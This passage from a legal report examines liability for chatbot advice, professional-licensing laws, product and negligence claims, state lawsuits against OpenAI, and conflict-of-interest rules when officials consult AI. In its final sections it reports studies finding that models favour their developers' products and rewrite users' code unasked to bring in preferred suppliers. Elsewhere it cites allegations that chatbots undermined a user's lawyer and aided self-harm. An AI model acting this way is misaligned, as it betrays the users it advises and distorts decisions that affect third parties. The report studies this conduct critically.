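Illinois went further, but only for therapy. An act in force since August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The act applies to therapists as well as companies, and the state's professional regulator can seek up to $10,000 per violation. It exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It is unclear whether this exemption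 covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use much as they would a therapist but which OpenAI does not market as one.

New York's Senate Bill 7263 is the broadest of the three. It would make a chatbot's operator liable for any substantive response that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it. It covers law, medicine and a long list of other professions, and injured users could sue for their losses. A notice saying that the chatbot is not human would be no defence. The bill exempts developers that only license a model to others, so a bank or clinic would be liable for its assistant even if another company developed the model. A Senate committee approved the bill early in 2026, but it is not law, and it will lapse when the two-year session ends that December unless it is enacted first.

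Only the New York bill would give people who receive advice a clear right to compensation. It would also give operators the strongest reason to make their chatbots refuse to give it.

### Utah's supervised prescriptions

Utah has instead tried letting an AI system practise under supervision. Its AI office can agree with a company to relax particular rules for a trial period. Under one agreement, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs that patients already take. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could work alone.

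Utah's trial looks a lot like the way a state trains a young doctor, with less supervision as the track record gets longer. It also lets the regulator withdraw permission to practise, as licensing normally does, which other states can't do with a chatbot. The company holds that permission and loses business if Utah ends the trial.

The method suits narrow tasks with a known set of right answers. Reviewing a few hundred renewals will reveal a common error but could easily miss one that harms one patient in ten thousand. Nobody could run a staged review of everything people ask ChatGPT about their health, so patients with complicated questions will keep asking a system that no state has approved.

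### The objections to a ban

OpenAI told the Chicago court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice", and this argument has considerable merit. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans get too little help or none with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. If chatbots refused to discuss individual cases, most of these people would not hire a lawyer instead.

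Dela Torre is a poor example of the problem, though, because she had a lawyer who had given her the right answer. The chatbot persuaded her not to believe him, and the litigation that followed burdened Nippon and two judges. Wider access to bad advice can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Hansen cites a survey in which 52% of Americans had used AI to check symptoms, and a third of those said they would skip or delay care if it told them care was unnecessary. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* cites a randomised Oxford study of more than 1,200 people, in which those who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario chose what to do no better than those who used their usual sources. The models, which dated from 2024, did much better than their users when given the same scenarios directly, so some of the failure came from the conversations rather than the models' capabilities.

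The case for a ban weakens as AI systems improve, and it is stronger for some questions than for others. A tenant who must answer an eviction notice by Friday has a lot to gain from an AI's advice and usually has no alternative. Someone thinking of stopping an anti-seizure drug can ask a doctor, and may die if the AI is wrong. A sensible rule would treat these cases differently, but the New York bill does not.

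The other objection is that advice is speech. Licensing boards used to assume that they could regulate what professionals say to clients, but in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that Texas could not stop a retired vet from emailing advice about animals he had not examined. The Second Circuit was more sympathetic to regulators in 2025. The charity Upsolve wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help people answer debt-collection suits. The court agreed that New York's ban restricted their speech, but told the trial judge to apply a less demanding test than the one he had used when he ruled for the charity.

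Those cases concerned human speakers, and whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is disputed. In a case against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, the judge rejected its free-speech defence at an early stage, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. The free-speech group FIRE supported an appeal on the question in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Even if the output is not the company's speech, users have a First Amendment interest in receiving information, and a court could strike down a ban on that ground.

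California's law is the least vulnerable of the three to this challenge, because the Constitution does not protect a business that misleads customers about who is treating them. New York's bill is the most vulnerable, because it would make operators liable for giving answers that only a licensed person may give, even when the answers are accurate. But California's law would also have helped Bowen Wan the least, unless ChatGPT had told her it was a doctor.

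## Can a harmed person sue the developer or operator over bad advice?

A person harmed by a chatbot's advice can sue for negligence or over a defective product without proving that its operator was practising medicine or law. Both claims work much better for people who suffer physical injury than for people who only lose money.

### Careless statements

The most obvious claim over bad advice is *negligent misstatement*, which the House of Lords allowed in *Hedley Byrne*. The same claim succeeded against Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid about $1,630 for two full-price flights and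 applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), deciding for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, found that every element of the claim was met. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. Its statement was misleading, as one of its staff had admitted. Moffatt's reliance on the statement was reasonable, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. That reliance caused the loss, because Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at short notice for the full price. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

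The remaining element was carelessness, and Rivers dealt with it in a few sentences. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of system its chatbot was, so he seems to have inferred the airline's carelessness mostly from the wrong answer. A better-prepared defendant would produce its test results. If they showed that the chatbot answered such questions correctly 999 times in 1,000, a judge might find that the company had taken reasonable care, even though this customer got a wrong answer.

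The ruling binds no other court. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) called it an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, warned fellow law academics that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The facts also favoured Moffatt unusually strongly, because the chatbot was answering for the airline about its own fares. If he had put the same question to ChatGPT, it would have been much harder to explain why OpenAI owed anyone a duty to get Air Canada's rules right.

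### Why lost money is harder to recover

Moffatt's loss was *purely financial*, meaning it did not result from an injury or damage to property. Courts are wary of such claims. The classic explanation comes from New York's highest court in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and a lender who relied on it lost money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Any number of people can rely on a wrong figure, whereas a physical accident usually harms only those nearby. Judges also expect people who deal in money to protect themselves, for example by paying for advice from someone who will take responsibility for it.

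American courts have since relaxed this rule, but most still limit the claim to a small group of people whom the speaker meant to guide, and to the kind of transaction the speaker had in mind. If false information leads to physical injury, however, the victim has to show little more than carelessness, reasonable reliance and a foreseeable danger.

Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability applies only partly to chatbots, even though they have many users. Each answer goes to one person, who asked for it, so the operator knows who may rely on it. But the amount at stake is still unpredictable, because an operator usually can't tell whether a question about capital gains tax concerns $500 or $5 million, and a model that gets the rule wrong may repeat the mistake to thousands of taxpayers.

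Courts could limit an operator's liability by asking what it had offered to do. An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel suggests that the operator of a chatbot marketed as an "intelligent assistant" might owe users the standard of information and advice they would get from a human secretary. The operator would then be liable if the chatbot got the date of a meeting wrong, but probably not for the failure of a tax scheme.

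### The UK taskforce's statement

English courts have decided very few AI liability cases, so lawyers there rely on the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, 2026). The statement is not law, but judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*).

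The taskforce thinks a business is responsible for a chatbot's false statements if it held the chatbot out as speaking for it, or represented that the statements were true. Air Canada would probably have lost on that basis in England too. But according to the law firm Slaughter and May, someone who passes on AI output as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. OpenAI could argue that it does this with ChatGPT. The taskforce also wants judges to focus on whether decisions about design, testing and deployment were careless, rather than on the output itself, so a wrong answer alone would prove less than it did in *Moffatt*.

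Whittaker, who advised the taskforce, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that developers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested, while the developer of a narrowly targeted application probably will be. This should protect a developer whose model ends up in a diagnostic tool it didn't know about, but should protect OpenAI much less when someone asks ChatGPT about chest pain, because OpenAI sells a health product and could hardly claim the question was unforeseeable. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also thinks that developers could be liable for creating a "source of danger", and that an application developer may take on a duty of care by issuing software updates.

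Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a trainee's mistake but not for an AI system's. English law also partly fills this gap with *non-delegable* duties, which leave whoever owes them responsible no matter who or what does the work. A hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is one example. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a hospital would probably be liable if an AI system harmed a patient, even if the hospital had used it carefully. A high-street accountant, however, owes no comparable duty to a client who has lost money.

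### Is advice a product?

Product liability is attractive to victims because they may not have to prove carelessness. If a bottle explodes in a customer's hand, she can sue its manufacturer even if the factory took every precaution. The main obstacle for victims of bad advice is that courts do not usually treat information as a product. Berbari and Laws quote the standard American definition of a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". They also cite a 2000 case in which a federal court in Kentucky refused to apply product liability to video games because thoughts and ideas are not products.

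The leading case on written advice is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the American publisher. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, partly because strict liability might deter people from sharing them. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no general duty to check what its authors write.

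The victims' best argument rested on cases about aeronautical charts, which the same court had treated as products. In 1981 it held that the chart company Jeppesen had sold a defective chart of the approach to Las Vegas. Every figure on the chart was correct, but two drawings that appeared to use the same scale did not. In 1985 the court held Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a dangerous landing procedure issued by the government. That ruling would count against an AI developer who blamed an error on its training data.

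In *Winter*, the court compared a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also resemble a compass.

A chatbot can resemble either the encyclopedia or the compass. When it explains in general terms how mushrooms differ, it resembles the encyclopedia. But a user can also send it a photograph of a mushroom and get the answer that she may eat it. This is closer to a compass reading, because she doesn't have to compare the mushroom with pictures herself, as a reader of the encyclopedia does. The publisher in *Winter* had also neither written nor edited the book, while an AI developer builds the system that composes the answer.

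The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion to *Winter* in its 2021 *KRONE* judgment. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on.

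### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs can try to avoid this obstacle by challenging a chatbot's design rather than its words. Megan Garcia did so after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI, a chatbot app for conversations with fictional people. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of her claims to proceed. The defendants had argued that the app was a service, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). Conway treated it as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

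The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, since Google had allegedly built the original model and helped to put it into the app. The law professor Eric Goldman worries that this could make every developer strictly liable for what other companies build on its models. But the allegations listed in his *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggest a narrower rule, because Google allegedly took a substantial part in the work.

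Conway decided only whether the case could continue, and no appeal court reviewed her ruling. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies settled several other families' suits at the same time, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

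Goldman calls Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. This objection is too harsh for age checks, which an app can have or lack regardless of what its characters say. It is stronger in a case about advice, because if a chatbot states the wrong dose of a drug, the defect seems to be in the words.

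Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, an article about the Nippon Life case, argues that ChatGPT's design is defective because it has no built-in refusal to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's situation. American courts usually find a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The article proposes refusals that users cannot override, notices about which court's rules apply, and outside vetting before release. It favors suing over the design rather than the outputs, because suits over outputs would invite a separate dispute about every conversation. A ruling about design would also apply to everyone who uses the system.

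With this argument, a plaintiff can sue the right company on a question that judges know how to answer, but it may not help Nippon. The insurer lost only money, mainly on lawyers, and most American courts do not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss. The proposed refusals would also block correct advice, and a jury comparing the two designs would have to weigh that against them. The jury might prefer a more modest alternative, such as training the model not to contradict a user's lawyer without good grounds.

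A second Stanford piece, the law school's *Architectural Negligence*, treats a March 2026 California verdict as encouraging. A jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligently designing platforms that caused addiction and mental health problems. The verdict shows that jurors will punish a technology company for its design choices. But an endless feed has the same pull whatever it contains, so the jurors did not have to decide whether any statement was wrong.

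### The EU directives

The EU has settled part of this question with Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A developer can be liable even if it was not careless, and it cannot exclude that liability by contract. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect was likely can ask the court to presume the defect. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt.

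Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data. They cannot claim for bad advice that causes purely financial loss. The lawmakers also wrote in the preamble that information is not a product, giving the content of media files and e-books as examples.

Chatbot advice that injures people looks like a malfunction, because answering questions is what the software is for. A developer will say that the advice is information, just like the advice about horseradish, but a chatbot's software produces the answer, whereas an e-book file only carries what a person wrote. Treating the advice as a malfunction therefore seems the better reading, though no court has ruled on it yet. If it is right, a European family in the position of Bowen Wan's parents could sue without proving carelessness. Even then,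 a man who lost his pension on a chatbot's advice could not use the directive.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped him. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault when an AI system causes harm. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the harmful output. The proposal left each country to decide which losses to compensate, so claims could have covered lost money. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

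The UK still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's previous directive. The taskforce thinks software alone is unlikely to count as "goods" under the act, so strict liability would cover an AI system inside a robot but not a chatbot. According to Whittaker, the Law Commission intends to review this.

### Section 230 and free speech

American defendants have two further defences. The first, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue Facebook over a stranger's post.

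The defence looks weak for a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which composes its own answers, because a company even partly responsible for creating the information does not qualify. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection would not cover AI-generated content. Stanford Law School's article on the Meta verdicts adds that OpenAI publishes detailed accounts of how it shapes its models' output, which makes it hard for the company to claim that it only passes information along. The defence would be stronger if a chatbot had only quoted a web page.

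The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. Character.AI's lawyers argued that courts had already dismissed similar suits over music, films and video games, according to a summary from George Mason University, and that users have a right to receive speech. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong because strings of words are speech by definition. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory.

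The critics are probably right that a chatbot's output is speech, but that doesn't settle whether a victim can sue over it. Doctors also give advice in words, and the First Amendment has never stopped patients from suing for malpractice. Licensing law gives less protection to advice on one person's case than to general information, and the same distinction should apply to chatbots.

### Disclaimers and the user's own choice

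The bank in *Hedley Byrne* escaped liability through a disclaimer, and OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. How much such a warning protects a company again depends on the kind of harm. In the UK, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and any other exclusions must be fair to consumers. American manufacturers generally cannot disclaim liability for injuries from a defective product. On this basis, Stanford Law School's first article argues that OpenAI's ban on relying on ChatGPT for legal advice would not cure a defective design.

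A disclaimer is more useful as evidence that nobody should have relied on the answer. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it. In 2025, the judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact.

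That reasoning will become less convincing as chatbots improve. It is reasonable to trust a system that is nearly always right about tax, and a standing notice that it may be wrong doesn't help the user identify which answer to doubt. The article in Counsel argues that contract terms and fixed warnings alone are too narrow a basis for defining what a provider owes.

An operator can also argue that the user caused the harm by choosing to follow the advice. Courts ask whether that choice was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. If the choice alone were a defense, every adviser would be excused, since clients always decide for themselves. Many American courts used to treat suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, but at the first stage of Garcia's case, Conway accepted that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that its makers could control.

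The user's choice is more likely to reduce the damages than to defeat the claim. The UK taskforce gives the example of someone who asks an AI system for a driving route and follows it despite knowing it is dangerous and a safer road exists. A court would probably reduce the award, as in the Grant Thornton case. The taskforce expects judges to be more lenient with private users than with businesses.

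Nippon has a harder problem with causation, because its costs came from someone else's choice: Graciela Dela Torre's decision to keep filing motions.

### Lawsuits by the states

A state can sue without finding an injured user who relied on a particular answer. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They rely on consumer protection laws, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

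Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints. The main allegation is that OpenAI promised a safe product when it knew the product was not safe. The states say that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, encouraged delusions and helped people to plan suicide or violence. They also accuse OpenAI of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable" and of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

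This approach avoids most obstacles a private plaintiff faces. The states object to what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, so they do not have to show that ChatGPT's advice is a product. Section 230 does not cover a company's own marketing, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. In most states, an attorney general does not have to prove that a particular customer relied on the claim or lost money, so even the tax advice can count against OpenAI.

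Similar cases have succeeded against social media companies. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, and the company was ordered to pay $375 million in penalties. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement covering claims by nearly every state.

Florida had sued OpenAI in June. Its complaint also includes claims of negligence and strict liability, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October. Attorneys general are politicians who choose whom to sue, and Klibanoff (2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*) points out that Altman competes with Elon Musk, who was funding the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate.

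An operator could avoid much of this liability by promising less. If OpenAI had always described ChatGPT as unreliable, the states would have had a much weaker claim that the company deceived anyone, even if the chatbot's advice were just as bad. Civil penalties normally go to the state, so a user who lost her savings on a chatbot's advice would usually still need a claim of her own.

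## Do conflict-of-interest laws apply when an official takes advice from an AI?

When a government official acts on biased advice, the public is harmed, often without finding out. Fiduciary loyalty protects private clients from self-interested advisers, while the US government relies on a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. The statute can apply to someone who only gives advice, provided that person works for the government.

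### Section 208, element by element

The statute, reproduced in FLRA's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes*, has four main elements.

The accused must be an officer or employee, usually of the executive branch. This includes a *special government employee*, someone an agency takes on for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Agencies use the category to bring in outside experts, who can keep their private jobs and salaries. A person can also become a special government employee without a formal appointment. In 1977, Justice Department lawyers considered a friend of the president who advised him informally. They thought the advice alone did not make him an employee, but coordinating the administration's work on an issue did.

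He must also have taken part "personally and substantially" in the government's work on the matter. The statute lists recommendations and "the rendering of advice" among the ways of taking part, so an adviser who never signs anything can still commit the crime.

The advice must concern a "particular matter", such as a contract, a claim or an application. Advice on which of three companies should get a cloud contract counts, but advice on whether the government should use more cloud computing is too broad.

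Finally, he must have known of a financial interest in the matter. The interest can be his own or that of his spouse, minor child or general partner. It can also belong to an organisation he serves as an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee, or to one with which he is negotiating for a job.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that an official with a conflict of interest meant to favour that interest, or that his advice was bad. The Supreme Court took this approach to an earlier version of the law in *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961). Adolphe Wenzell, a vice president of the investment bank First Boston, had advised the government part-time on the cost of financing a power plant. His bank was likely to arrange the financing, and later did. The Court ruled that the government didn't have to honour the contract, even without proof that Wenzell had been corrupt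 or that the government had lost money.

Under a separate section, a violation carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful, and a fine. The Justice Department can instead sue for a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation, or the amount the person was paid for the prohibited conduct if that is more.

An official with a conflict can comply by recusing himself, which means staying out of the matter. Most special government employees file a confidential report of their assets and outside jobs so that an ethics official can spot conflicts in advance. An official can also ask for a waiver. He must fully disclose the interest, and the person responsible for his appointment must decide in writing, before he takes part, that the interest is too small to affect his work. Members of advisory committees can get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential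 conflict. The public can ask to see these waivers. In 2025 the White House granted waivers to David Sacks, a technology investor who was advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. Critics who objected could read the reasons for the waivers and dispute them.

### One cloud contract, two advisers

Suppose an agency has to choose among three cloud suppliers, and an AI developer owns 10% of one of them. The agency borrows an engineer from the developer for two months as a special government employee. She compares the bids and recommends the supplier that her employer partly owns.

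She has probably committed a crime if she knew about the stake, even though she honestly thought the supplier was the best of the three. She is a government employee who advised on a contract, and the law treats her employer's financial interest as her own even if she owns no shares. She should have told the agency about the stake and then either obtained a waiver or left the comparison to someone else.

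Suppose an official gives the three bids to the developer's AI system instead, and it recommends the same supplier for the same reasons. The contract is still a particular matter, and the advice may have influenced the decision just as much. But nobody appointed the AI to any position, and it owns no shares. It isn't the developer's employee either, so there is no basis for treating the developer's interest as its own. It also may have no information about the stake, which the developer could have bought after training the model.

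The official who asked the question is a government employee, but she has no financial interest in the result. Knowing about the developer's stake does not make it hers, because the statute attributes a company's interest to her only if she works for the company or has another listed link to it. She would have a conflict of interest if she owned shares in the developer.

The developer has the financial interest but holds no government post. A company or its executives can sometimes be guilty of helping an official break section 208. In 2004 a judge sentenced Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, to nine months in prison for negotiating a job with Boeing while handling its business. Boeing's finance chief, Michael Sears, pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting the offence. An official who takes advice from an AI normally doesn't break section 208, so there is no offence for anyone to aid.

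This is an accountability gap in the strict sense, since the engineer could go to prison for giving advice that nobody would be punished for if it came from her employer's software. The losing bidders can still challenge the award before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts, and the agency then has to defend its choice with reasons from the bids themselves. But a bidder has little reason to suspect a conflict if it does not know that the agency used an AI, or does not know who owns the AI's developer.

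### Do models favour their developers?

The gap matters more because several experiments suggest that models favor their developers' business. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, had models rank their own companies and competitors for work in coding, mathematics, science and other fields. They compared the rankings with benchmark scores, because a company whose product is the best can fairly be ranked first. On average, the models placed their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified. The bias appeared in every company's models and was strongest in OpenAI's.

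A shift of 0.2 positions is like moving up one place in one list out of five. That hardly matters to someone who reads the whole list and tries several products, but it matters more in a tender, where only the first-placed bidder gets the contract.

Models can also favour a company without being asked for a recommendation. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) found that models write code that favours their developers' own products and services over comparable alternatives, and that the bias grows when the model works as an agent. In a small example from Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, always made Claude the chairman when it assembled several models into a council. An agency could come to depend on one supplier in this way before any official has chosen it, and a later tender would then favour that supplier because the agency's software already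 uses its services.

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the experiment closest to the cloud example, tested seven models on six types of coding task in 30 realistic settings and recorded whose services the code used. The models mostly favoured Google and Amazon, and sometimes rewrote a user's existing code to bring in a preferred supplier without being asked. Yet other companies made most of the seven models, whose preferences may simply reflect which services appear most often in the code they learned from. Those models are old now, but a rule that looks for financial interests would still miss this kind of bias, even though it hurts other suppliers as much as a financially motivated bias would.

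*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers got one model to identify as another, it switched to favoring the assigned identity. The bias also appeared when models judged proposals for security software, a task similar to evaluating bids.

That result gives agencies an easy check for bias. An official can run the same comparison several times, changing the identity given to the model or removing the bidders' names, and see whether the recommendation changes. Nobody can do this with a human consultant. The check would not catch every bias, because a model might still prefer technical features that only one supplier offers.

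None of these experiments involved a real tender or a developer with a stake in an outside bidder. A model never exposed to information about such a stake may well give fair advice. But Congress did not make the human engineer's guilt depend on whether her advice was fair, because it is hard to prove afterwards what influenced her.

### Organisational conflicts of interest

Procurement law can reach the AI's developer. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, has long contained rules on *organisational conflicts of interest*. A company has such a conflict when its other business could prevent it from giving the government impartial advice, or gives it an unfair advantage in competing for a contract.

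Lawyers usually distinguish three types of organizational conflict of interest. A company has *biased ground rules* if it helps write the requirements for a contract that it then competes for. It has *unequal access to information* if it sees a rival's confidential data while working for the government. Its *objectivity is impaired* if it has to judge its own products, or those of an affiliate or competitor. A consultancy that compared the three cloud bids while owning 10% of a bidder would have impaired objectivity.

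The contracting officer, who is in charge of the purchase, must look for significant conflicts before awarding the contract and avoid, neutralise or mitigate them. Companies usually propose a mitigation plan, which can become part of the contract. Keeping two teams separate may be enough to protect a rival's confidential data, but it does little for impaired objectivity, because the company gains from biased advice whichever team gives it. In that case the company might hand the evaluation to an unconnected subcontractor, sell its stake or decline the work. The agency can also waive the rules if it decides applying them would not serve the government's interest.

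A company with a conflict of interest it can't resolve may lose the contract. If the agency ignored the conflict when it awarded the contract, a competitor can ask the Government Accountability Office to overturn the award, but it needs hard facts rather than suspicion. The conflict doesn't lead to prison unless there is also a separate crime, such as fraud.

These rules have been changing. Congress passed a law in December 2022 that requires the regulators to define organisational conflicts and give examples, and the regulators proposed new text in January 2025. Three months later, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire FAR. The regulators published the replacement text part by part, and agencies began using it before the rulemaking was complete, through authorised departures from the formal regulation called "deviations". The wording that governs a purchase can therefore depend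 on the agency and the contract date. The rewrite can shorten the conflict rules, but the 2022 law prevents the regulators from removing them entirely.

### Advice bought as software

Under any of these versions, the rules work best when the government knows it is buying advice. If an agency hires a company to evaluate cloud bids with an AI system, the contracting officer can ask about the investments of both the company and the model's developer. But most officials who consult a chatbot do so under a general software licence. The government buys commercial products largely on the terms other customers get, and the contracting officer has little reason to demand a mitigation plan from the seller of an office tool.

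A check at the time of purchase also cannot deal with conflicts that depend on what officials later ask the AI. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for each agency to get ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. Nobody could have reviewed in advance every question that officials would ask. Google also sells cloud services to the government, so an official who asks Gemini to compare cloud suppliers is consulting one of the likely bidders.

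An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. But the order was a response to political bias, and it does not require sellers to disclose which bidders they have invested in.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to identify conflicts of interest among people who act for it and influence its purchasing decisions, even if they are not on its staff. The authority must also record how it has dealt with those conflicts. Courts might well decide that a chatbot's developer is only a supplier and does not act for the authority. Still, having to record who influenced its choice makes an authority more likely to notice if a bidder's software was one of the influences.

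### Contractors in government offices

The AI case resembles an older gap in American law. Section 208 generally does not apply to employees of private contractors, though many of them work alongside federal officials and do much the same work. In 2008 GAO examined 21 Defense Department offices and found that contractors' staff outnumbered government employees in 15. An official who advised on a contract affecting a company in which she held shares could be prosecuted, while a contractor's employee who gave the same advice would risk at most losing his job.

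Congress ordered a remedy that year, and the resulting rule took effect in 2011. It covers contractors' staff who help the government buy things, for instance by drafting requirements or evaluating bids. Their employer must collect information about their financial interests, keep anyone with a conflict off the work, and report violations to the government. An employer that fails can lose payments or the contract.

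The rule fills much of the gap for human contractors without making them government employees, so it is a natural model for AI. But it relies on questioning individuals about their own and their families' finances. If a contractor replaces an analyst with an AI system, there is one fewer person to question, and the rule does not cover the investments of the system's developer. It also excludes purchases of commercial products and services, which is how governments usually buy AI.

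### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian government announced that an AI system called Diella would be a minister and oversee public procurement. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times (2025). McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes him as saying that "she has no personal interests" and does not need to be paid. Diella's avatar made similar claims to parliament, according to Global Finance's *Albania*.

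This is true of the software, and Diella would easily pass section 208's financial test. But a state agency, AKSHI, built the system with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Those organisations have their own interests, and Microsoft sells services to governments. The presidential decree was more realistic than the speeches because, as Tirana Times notes, it made Rama personally responsible for Diella.

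Three months after the announcement, anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy placed under house arrest. Tirana Times reports that prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated public tenders. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reports that the investigation covers 12 tenders, many of them for maintaining government servers, and that the agency is suspected of choosing the winners in advance. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency was still under investigation in September 2026, on Diella's first anniversary. The allegations concern the people who ran the agency and its tenders, not anything Diella recommended.

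Anila Bisha, the actor who lent Diella her face and voice, has sued the government, AKSHI and Rama. She says her contract covered only a digital assistant on the government's website, and she wants the court to suspend the "minister" while it decides the case, according to Tirana Times.

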